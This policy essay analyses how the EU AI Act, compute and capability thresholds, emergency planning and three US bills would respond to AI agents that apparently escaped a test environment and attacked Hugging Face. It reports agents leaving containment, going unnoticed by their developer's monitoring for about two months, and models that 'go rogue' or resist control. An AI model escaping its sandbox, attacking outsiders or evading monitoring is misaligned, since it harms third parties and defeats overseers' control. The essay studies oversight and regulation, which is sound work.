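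The Next Web reported that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship, whereas MLex and Küsters describe the models as unreleased. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol broadly in July. The dispute remains if the escape happened before that launch, but if it happened afterwards, the exemption would be hard to invoke for Sol.

The Commission could also treat the escapes as evidence of poor risk assessment, and the people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents might count as such a failure. Both companies signed the code, which requires developers to assess risks during development, not just after release. Officials could then examine how a company prepared for a model it meant to sell, without having to show that the test itself was a regulated activity. But the Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, and the code is only a means of complying with it. A court would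 still have to decide whether the exemption removes the duty to assess risks before release.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, told MLex that nobody should read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an agent that leaves a controlled environment. His view is persuasive given the exemption's purpose. It protects research because laboratory work normally harms nobody outside the laboratory, and that reason no longer applies once a model attacks an outsider. But a company facing a fine can fairly reply that the exemption covers "any" testing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to publish its interpretation. He told MLex that deciding case by case did not provide enough legal certainty and that the Act would need updating if the exemption proved too broad.

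### What the Act supplied

Both companies had volunteered documents, and they might have answered a letter from the Commission even without the Act. But the AI Office thought the documents inadequate, and the Act allowed it to send a formal request that carries a penalty for false or missing answers. CAISI, the American testing unit, had worked with developers through agreements and had no comparable power to make them answer.

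The Act also let the Commission begin by asking more than 30 companies about containment and monitoring. It can therefore find out whether the two companies that disclosed escapes were less careful than the others or more honest. Questioning only those two would have discouraged other companies from disclosing anything. In June, by contrast, the US Commerce Department had judged two models from one developer without publishing a standard that others could apply.

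The EU's code of practice covered loss of control before any of these models escaped, the scientific panel already existed, and the steps from a regulator's request to a fine were public, so officials did not have to invent a legal theory about exports. A developer can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. This is close to the transparent statutory process that Anthropic, which is now subject to the EU's rules, called for in June.

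An official who can act only through a set procedure is also less able to overreact. The Commission did not take any model off the market in August. The Act was probably not the only reason for this restraint. The incidents were over by the time the public heard of them, and the EU would have been reluctant to cut its own businesses off from the leading American models.

### Where the gaps were

The largest gap is in when the law begins to apply. The drafters foresaw that models might hack or escape control, but they tied most duties to market release, on the product-safety assumption that products become dangerous when they reach customers. A toy is harmless while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent with network access can do damage before anyone outside the company knows it exists. Lagodinsky said the risk arises with "technological availability", regardless of whether there has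 been a public launch.

Reporting has the same flaw. Küsters observes that the public knows only what two companies were willing to say about the Hugging Face incident. He recommends a channel for reporting serious incidents during testing, and compares it with aviation, where independent investigators look into accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. The Act's definition of a serious incident may also leave out a break-in at a technology company, because it covers only deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. The code does list serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks by a model, and gives signatories five days to report them.

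Even a perfect reporting rule would have worked slowly in this case, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed. By Küsters' account, OpenAI's monitoring did not catch what its models were doing, and staff discovered it about two months later because of an unrelated outage. This supports the demand, in an open letter that Uuk summarises, for the EU to build its own capacity to check developers' claims, since the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations.

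The remaining doubts are about how strongly and how quickly the Act can be enforced. The Commission may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the penalty for refusing is a fine. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, therefore understated the Act's powers when he told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict a model in the European market and can at most impose fines, though he is right that enforcement ultimately depends on fines. The Commission also has to evaluate a model and find serious grounds for concern before it can demand that the developer reduce a systemic risk. Roughly five months will have passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the earliest likely date for a formal investigation. That delay is acceptable for an inquiry into a past event but would be far too long if an agent were still active in other organisations' networks.

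*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 29 specialists in European AI policy in mid-2024, very few of them from industry. They broadly agreed that keeping AI rules useful as technology changes would depend more on enforcement than on the law's scope or technical details. Events support them on enforcement, since for a year developers had duties that the Commission had no power to enforce. But they seem to have underrated scope. Even with far more staff, the AI Office would still face the argument that Article 2(8) puts the tests outside the law.

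An amendment could close that gap, but these escapes are a narrow basis for one. Simply removing the exemption would burden many researchers whose work endangers nobody. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act already threatens academics who publish code and models alongside their papers, as most do. A clause about agents that break out of test environments would miss an unreleased model that thieves copy, or one that sabotages a company's security from inside while employees are using it. A better amendment would keep the exemption for ordinary research and withdraw it from any systemic-risk model, released or not, that could seriously harm people outside the company. Until then, the Commission could, as Küsters suggests, use the code or guidance on the reporting duty to explain how developers should report such incidents, which would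 not require a new law.

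## Deciding thresholds, responses and powers in advance

A framework that a government writes before an event needs a trigger, a planned response and a legal power to carry it out. The EU had all of these on paper by August 2026, but most of its duties began only when a developer released a model, which was too late for agents that escaped during testing.

### Counting computation

President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California and New York adopted the same threshold, and the EU set its own at 10²⁵.

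Developers know roughly how much computation a training run will need before they start it, so officials can learn which models a law will cover months before anyone can test them. A compute threshold also doesn't require guessing which ability will turn out to be dangerous, so the law covers any model above it, whether the danger is hacking or something nobody has thought to test for.

Compute thresholds are weak because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computation. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published some of the company's internal figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That count covers the later stages of training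 as well as the first, and some of these models advanced the frontier. In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" does not rule out Mythos and Fable having used more. A law triggered at 10²⁶ operations may therefore have covered the two models that caused the alarm and missed others from the same company.

Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations to train in late 2023 would take about 7 × 10²⁴ in late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold. To keep covering the same ability, a legislature would have to divide its threshold by three each year.

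Anthropic supported California's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese report on remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish. At the rate in the example, that change would offset about two years of progress. McCandlish also said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. It is unclear how he knows this, since the models involved were OpenAI's and he said Anthropic cannot see other developers' training figures.

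Anthropic has a stake in where the threshold is set. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company thinks it trains more efficiently than they do. That makes the proposal look less self-serving. But McCandlish's statement also promotes Anthropic's efficiency as the company prepares to sell shares, and a wider rule would require rivals to do some of the safety work that Anthropic already pays for.

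In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training. Under his plan, laboratories would agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models to a stated standard. Loss falls when algorithms improve as well as when computation grows, so it avoids the main problem with counting operations. But it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make a model much better at hacking in that stage without changing its pretraining loss.

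### Measuring abilities

A capability threshold is based on a direct measure of the dangerous skill. Dean Ball (2026) proposed one in *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* on May 4, four weeks after Anthropic unveiled Mythos. The White House had just refused to let Anthropic share the model more widely. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called this a licensing regime with no basis in law or technical reality. He wanted CAISI, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to replace it within a few months with a published threshold for one ability, finding flaws in software.

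Testers would examine three versions of each model: one with no safeguards; one with only the safeguards built into the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse; and one that also has the developer's outside protections, such as classifiers. The final score would be a weighted or unweighted average of the three. A developer could release a model at once if it scored below the threshold but would have to stagger the release if it scored above.

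Ball would also set a minimum for the threshold, equal to the score of the best open-weight model available anywhere in the world. This minimum would rise whenever a better open-weight model appeared. It makes sense to have one because there is little point in holding back an ability that anyone can download.

The scores below are invented. They are based on the assumptions that officials set the threshold exactly at the floor and that users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, so it scores the same in every version.

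| Model | No safeguards | Built-in safeguards only | All safeguards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's closed model | 90 | 45 | 15 | 50 |
| Best open-weight model in May | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Best open-weight model in November | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |

In May the closed model is above the threshold, so the company has to stagger its release. By November the floor has risen to 55, and the company can sell the unchanged model to everyone.

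The closed model still scores 90 without safeguards, which the averages obscure. Anyone who finds a complete bypass in November gains 35 points over the best model they could download. Weighting the versions equally assumes that attackers defeat every safeguard a third of the time, and nobody has measured whether they do. Officials could instead base the weights on how often skilled testers break through, or compare the versions one by one, in which case this model would still need a staggered release.

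A rising floor also lets foreign developers decide when American restrictions end. *After Mythos*, a memo by Rosen and Covino for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, puts China's AI ecosystem seven to eight months behind the US frontier. If open-weight models were equally far behind in hacking, the floor would have risen to the level of Mythos Preview around the end of 2026. Ball's scheme would therefore have given defenders a head start of some months, which is useful if they spend it patching software.

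However, the floor rises whether or not the new level is safe. If a careless developer published an open-weight model that could design pathogens, and officials applied the same method to biology, the floor would rise to that level and other companies could release equally dangerous products. Although each release would add little to what was already available, a hosted product with a simple chat window can give an ability to people who would never manage to run a large model themselves.

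Ball lists several problems with the scheme. Officials will have to test for a growing number of dangerous abilities and grade increasingly varied and complicated safeguards, all very quickly. CAISI had a budget of under $10 million and no authorisation from Congress, and the White House had just dismissed its new director because he came from Anthropic. CAISI also belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator and has little wish to become one.

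A test of hacking skill also can't detect dangers unrelated to hacking. Ball leaves room for other categories "to be defined in the future", but until officials define one, a model with an unlisted ability would pass. Compute thresholds and capability thresholds therefore suit different duties. Governments can use a threshold based on computation or spending to require developers to test widely and report what they find, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. Evidence of what a model can do is a better basis for keeping it off the market.

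### Planning what to do when a model crosses the line

Rosen and Covino want the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to develop warning indicators with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Each indicator would track how close frontier models are to a level of capability that threatens national security. In advance, officials would tie the indicators to actions, such as stricter export controls or more spending on automated defence.

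The memo gives no figures, so suppose one indicator is how often the best model completes the British institute's simulated attack on a company network. Government agencies would have to speed up their patching when the rate reached 10%, and hospitals and water companies would get early access to the model at 30%. Mythos finished the attack in three of ten attempts, so it would have triggered both measures without officials first having to argue about whether Anthropic was exaggerating. But no earlier model had finished it even once, so Mythos would have crossed both thresholds on the same day, and the lower one would have given no advance warning.

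An indicator also gives no warning of dangers it doesn't measure, so another of the memo's proposals, a Rapid Emergency Assessment Council for Threats, may be more useful against a surprise. The council would meet whenever an incident passed a set level of severity, and it could call on a reserve of experts whom the government had already vetted and given security clearances. Because any sufficiently severe incident would trigger a meeting, whatever its cause, the council could deal with a danger that nobody had listed, though usually only after some harm had occurred.

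*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) starts from what a government must be able to do in a crisis, whereas most governments rank dangers by likelihood and impact, then prepare for the worst ones. Pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as happened with COVID-19. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. A novel danger from AI could easily be left out on both grounds, because nobody has a sound way to estimate its likelihood.

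Mengesha and colleagues instead choose scenarios for their variety. They use four classes of danger: hacking, biology, loss of control, and concentration of power. Within each class they define three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the harm, and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations. They then list actions that a government might need to take, each with a target, such as containing a model's deployment. They call these actions "capabilities", meaning things a government can do rather than things a model can do.

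Raters judge every action against every scenario. They decide whether it applies (*A*), whether the government could take it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also score its effectiveness (*E*) and its harmful side effects (*X*) from 1 to 3. A government then picks a rule for setting priorities. A cautious one might favour "no-regret" actions and rank each by

the number of scenarios in which *A* = 1, *E* ≥ 2 and *X* ≤ 2

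In a pilot, mobilising the relevant institutions ranked at or near the top under almost every rule. The exception was a rule that counted only decisive actions (*E* = 3). Under it, mobilisation qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing a model's deployment qualified in 32%, more than any other action. Coordination therefore helps in most crises but is seldom decisive. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the pilot's 13 actions and had no substitute for any of them, so lacking the power to take even one could ruin the whole response.

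These results are only illustrative, because the team did the rating itself and rated just 13 of its 65 actions, none more than twice. The method is promising because the actions it lists may also be needed for dangers it doesn't list. For example, officials need much the same legal power to cut a model off from rented computers whether the model is copying itself or helping someone make a pathogen.

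A poor choice of scenarios can undermine this advantage. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency once drew up its list of target capabilities from 15 national scenarios, 12 of which concerned terrorism, so the list emphasised terrorism at the expense of other threats. A focusing event can therefore distort even systematic planning by influencing which examples planners include. Deciding beforehand what features the scenarios should have makes such a bias easier to see, but someone still has to choose those features.

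China already has a general system for emergencies, which Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. The country's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. Officials have used the system for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply the same phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity.

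China's existing AI rules mostly concern harmful content and ordinary security. Zhang and colleagues propose that developers prepare for catastrophes by setting capability thresholds and safeguards in advance, in the first phase, and testing their models regularly, in the second. They compare this to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. But developers can only set thresholds for dangers they have thought of, so emergency response matters more when something else happens. China's later phases may cope better with a surprise because agencies can rescue people and restore services without first agreeing on what kind of AI failure caused the damage.

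The EU's code of practice partly addresses the same weakness by requiring developers to define at least one level of risk that no existing model has reached, and to estimate when their models might reach it. This makes companies plan for stronger versions of known dangers, but not for new kinds of danger.

### A statutory power to stop a model

A plan is of little use if nobody has the legal authority to carry it out. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's export letter of June 2026 took Fable offline within a day, but it had no end date and set no standard for repairs.

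The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would still let the government act quickly, but under a set procedure. The secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk of a catastrophe with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage. The bill's definition of a catastrophe is much like the one in California's law, but also includes help with a cyber weapon.

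In an emergency the secretary could begin with a provisional order. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first. If there was no time for that, the secretary could skip it but would have to explain why in writing. The order would have to describe where the risk comes from, what the developer must stop doing, any repair that would remove the danger, and when the secretary will lift the restrictions. Officials could limit the order to certain users or uses, so they could block hacking requests without restricting students and doctors.

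A provisional order would last at most 45 days. To continue it, the secretary would have to issue a written finding that sets out the facts and the main reasons. The resulting final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding.

If this had been the law on June 12, Lutnick would have had to tell Anthropic what was wrong and what would fix it. Anthropic could have asked for a hearing within ten days, and he would have had to decide within 30 days of the request and bear the burden of justifying the order. A judge would probably have played no part, because the real controls lasted 18 days and courts could not review a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final one replaced it. Lutnick would also have had to send the order to Congress within three days, but the public might have seen no official explanation until he lifted it. For a short suspension,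 the required contents of the order would protect a developer more than the right to go to court.

The bill only partly settles whether to compare a model with its rivals, a question that was central in June. Help with a cyber weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". Anthropic could have argued that the public already had such help from GPT-5.5. But the bill's separate exception for public information covers only information that people can find in "a source other than a foundation model", and GPT-5.5 is a foundation model. Officials could use that wording to treat an ability shared by every leading model as a danger in each of them.

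The procedure also has weaknesses. Before making a finding, the secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment, but only if the department had already published methods for one. A secretary could avoid this requirement by not publishing any. A deadline for publishing the methods would close this gap. The secretary could also choose the officer who hears the developer's objections.

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This clause would have been very relevant to the June letter, but an official might avoid it by giving a different reason. In that letter, Lutnick cited the danger that foreign military-intelligence users could deploy the models, and a future secretary might call that a matter of export policy. The clause wouldn't protect models trained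 with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, because the bill doesn't count them as frontier models. Many of Anthropic's recent models apparently belong to this group, so the bill would give officials no emergency power over them, but officials could still send an export letter.

### Public officials or private verifiers

Ball argues that the government should not have this power alone, because it has a conflict of interest over software flaws. Companies that maintain software want to find and fix flaws. Governments want this too, but they are also the only legitimate organisations with a reason to want the world's software to be less secure, because their spies and military hackers use flaws to break into other countries' systems. Governments therefore sometimes keep the flaws they discover secret.

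The US government uses a committee procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide when to tell a software maker about a flaw. The government has kept some flaws in widely used American products secret. If many companies could use a model like Mythos, they would find and repair some of these flaws, which would make customers safer and American spies less effective. Ball would gladly accept that tradeoff. He fears that a regulator with sole power over model releases would keep strong models for the state, and that presidents of either party would use the power against their opponents.

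The executive order of June 2026 gives Ball's argument some support. It lets the director of the NSA decide which models are dangerous enough to cover, and the NSA gathers foreign intelligence as well as protecting government systems. But the order also set up a clearinghouse to help companies distribute patches, and no public evidence suggests that officials restricted Fable to keep their own hacking tools working. The conflict of interest is also specific to hacking, since no legitimate agency benefits if people remain vulnerable to a new pathogen. Ball's argument is therefore a good reason to keep intelligence agencies from deciding alone about hacking models. It is a weaker objection to a civilian regulator with a broader remit, although his worry about political abuse would still apply.

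Ball instead proposes that private, nonpartisan, government-licensed bodies check developers' safety claims. The FRONTIER Act adopts a version of this. The largest developers would each have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" and give it access to their staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the organization would report on whether the developer's precautions were good enough that the benefits of its models outweighed the catastrophic risks. It would have to refer any imminent danger to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours, but could not itself stop a model.

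Private verifiers can be captured by the companies that pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to judge their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. AI verifiers might depend on even fewer clients. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one. A verifier that angered one of these companies could lose a large part of its income.

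The bill has some defences against this. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and they could lose their licence if a model they had approved proved inadequately protected. Congress's audit office would report every year on whether they were still independent, which the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* describes as a lesson from finance. But the bill would protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, unless their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, and this removes one reason for them to be careful. Congress could reduce the danger by having the regulator assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

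Several of the people behind these proposals have an interest in them. When Ball wrote the essay, he was an affiliate of Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on state bills to authorise such verifiers. He disclosed this affiliation. In June 2026 he joined OpenAI, one of the companies that verifiers would examine. This does not weaken his argument about software flaws, but he prefers private bodies to a public regulator, and his employer now has a stake in that choice.

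Anthropic's chief executive proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they include testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside a company with the same access as its employees, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Evaluators inside the company might notice an escaped agent sooner than an auditor who reports twice a year. But a rich laboratory can afford them more easily than a new competitor can, and a speed limit may help whichever company is ahead when it takes effect.

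### Three bills in Congress

None of the three main federal bills had become law by early December 2026. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its term ends in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Bill | What sets it off | Limits on the power | Most general part | Part closest to recent events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk from a model above 10²⁶ operations | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90; court review of final orders | Duties to assess and report catastrophic risks | Ban on using other powers for the same purpose |
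| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident, such as loss of control | No end date; appeal to the department, then a court | Duty to be able to shut down any covered system | Focus on models that resist or escape control |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Abilities at or above human level across many fields | Pause lasts until a regulator has rules | Ban that applies whatever the model is for | Announcement that cited the Hugging Face attack |

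The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23 and was still pending there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Much of it predates the summer's incidents. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft from June that had already borrowed the 10²⁶ compute threshold and the definition of catastrophic risk from state laws. The bill covers several kinds of weapons and includes models that a company uses only internally, so it is much less case-driven than the June executive order, whose tests cover only hacking. Developers would also have to report any loss of control over a model, even a harmless one during a test. For models above the compute threshold, this would close the reporting gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed in Europe.

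The threshold is the bill's most serious flaw. Officials could raise it by regulation but never lower it, even though they would have to take account of advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower it. The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers, such as safety disclosures, audits and incident reports. If 10²⁶ turned out to be too high, neither federal officials nor state legislatures could correct it, and Congress might not act until after another incident.

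Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident (Rozen, 2026, *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*). Lieu presented the bill as an answer to models that go rogue. But the draft is time-stamped July 13, so the sponsors had probably written it before the disclosure and then found a use for it, as Kingdon would have predicted. The phrase "loss-of-control scenario" is older still and appears in a 2025 Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki.

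The bill would require large developers to be able to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down. That ability is useful against almost any danger, but the power to order a shutdown is narrower. The Department of Homeland Security could use it only after deciding that an incident "has occurred", so it could not act on a warning alone. A method of bypassing a model's safeguards, like the one Amazon reported in June, probably wouldn't count as an incident, because the definition covers systems that act against their developer's or operator's wishes.

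The bill might not cover the Hugging Face incident either. It excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. Lawyers could argue that this wasn't red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". This is almost the same as the dispute over the EU's research exemption, and Congress could settle it in advance by adding one sentence about tests that affect outsiders.

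A shutdown order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but it would have no expiry date. A developer could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours. If the department did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused, and the developer could go to a federal appeals court. This route to a judge could be much quicker than the one in the FRONTIER Act.

The bill's coverage also depends on money, as it applies to systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current cloud prices. At an assumed $2 an hour for a chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ operations. The threshold in operations would rise as computing got cheaper, doubling if the price halved. But the department would have to update the definition every year and could lower the threshold, which makes it easier to correct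 than the FRONTIER Act's.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it that month. The announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), but the bill covers far more than such attacks. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It would also ban systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules and a process for reviewing models.

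Because this ban concerns a general level of ability, it could cover a danger that nobody has listed. But the sponsors' summary includes no test for human-level performance and does not specify how many fields count as broad. Some existing models already outperform most people at mathematics, programming and several other kinds of intellectual work, so a strict official could apply the ban to them, while a lenient one could wait for a system that is better than people at nearly everything. It is also unclear when the pause would end. If Congress created the regulator but did not fund it, a measure the sponsors call temporary could last for years.
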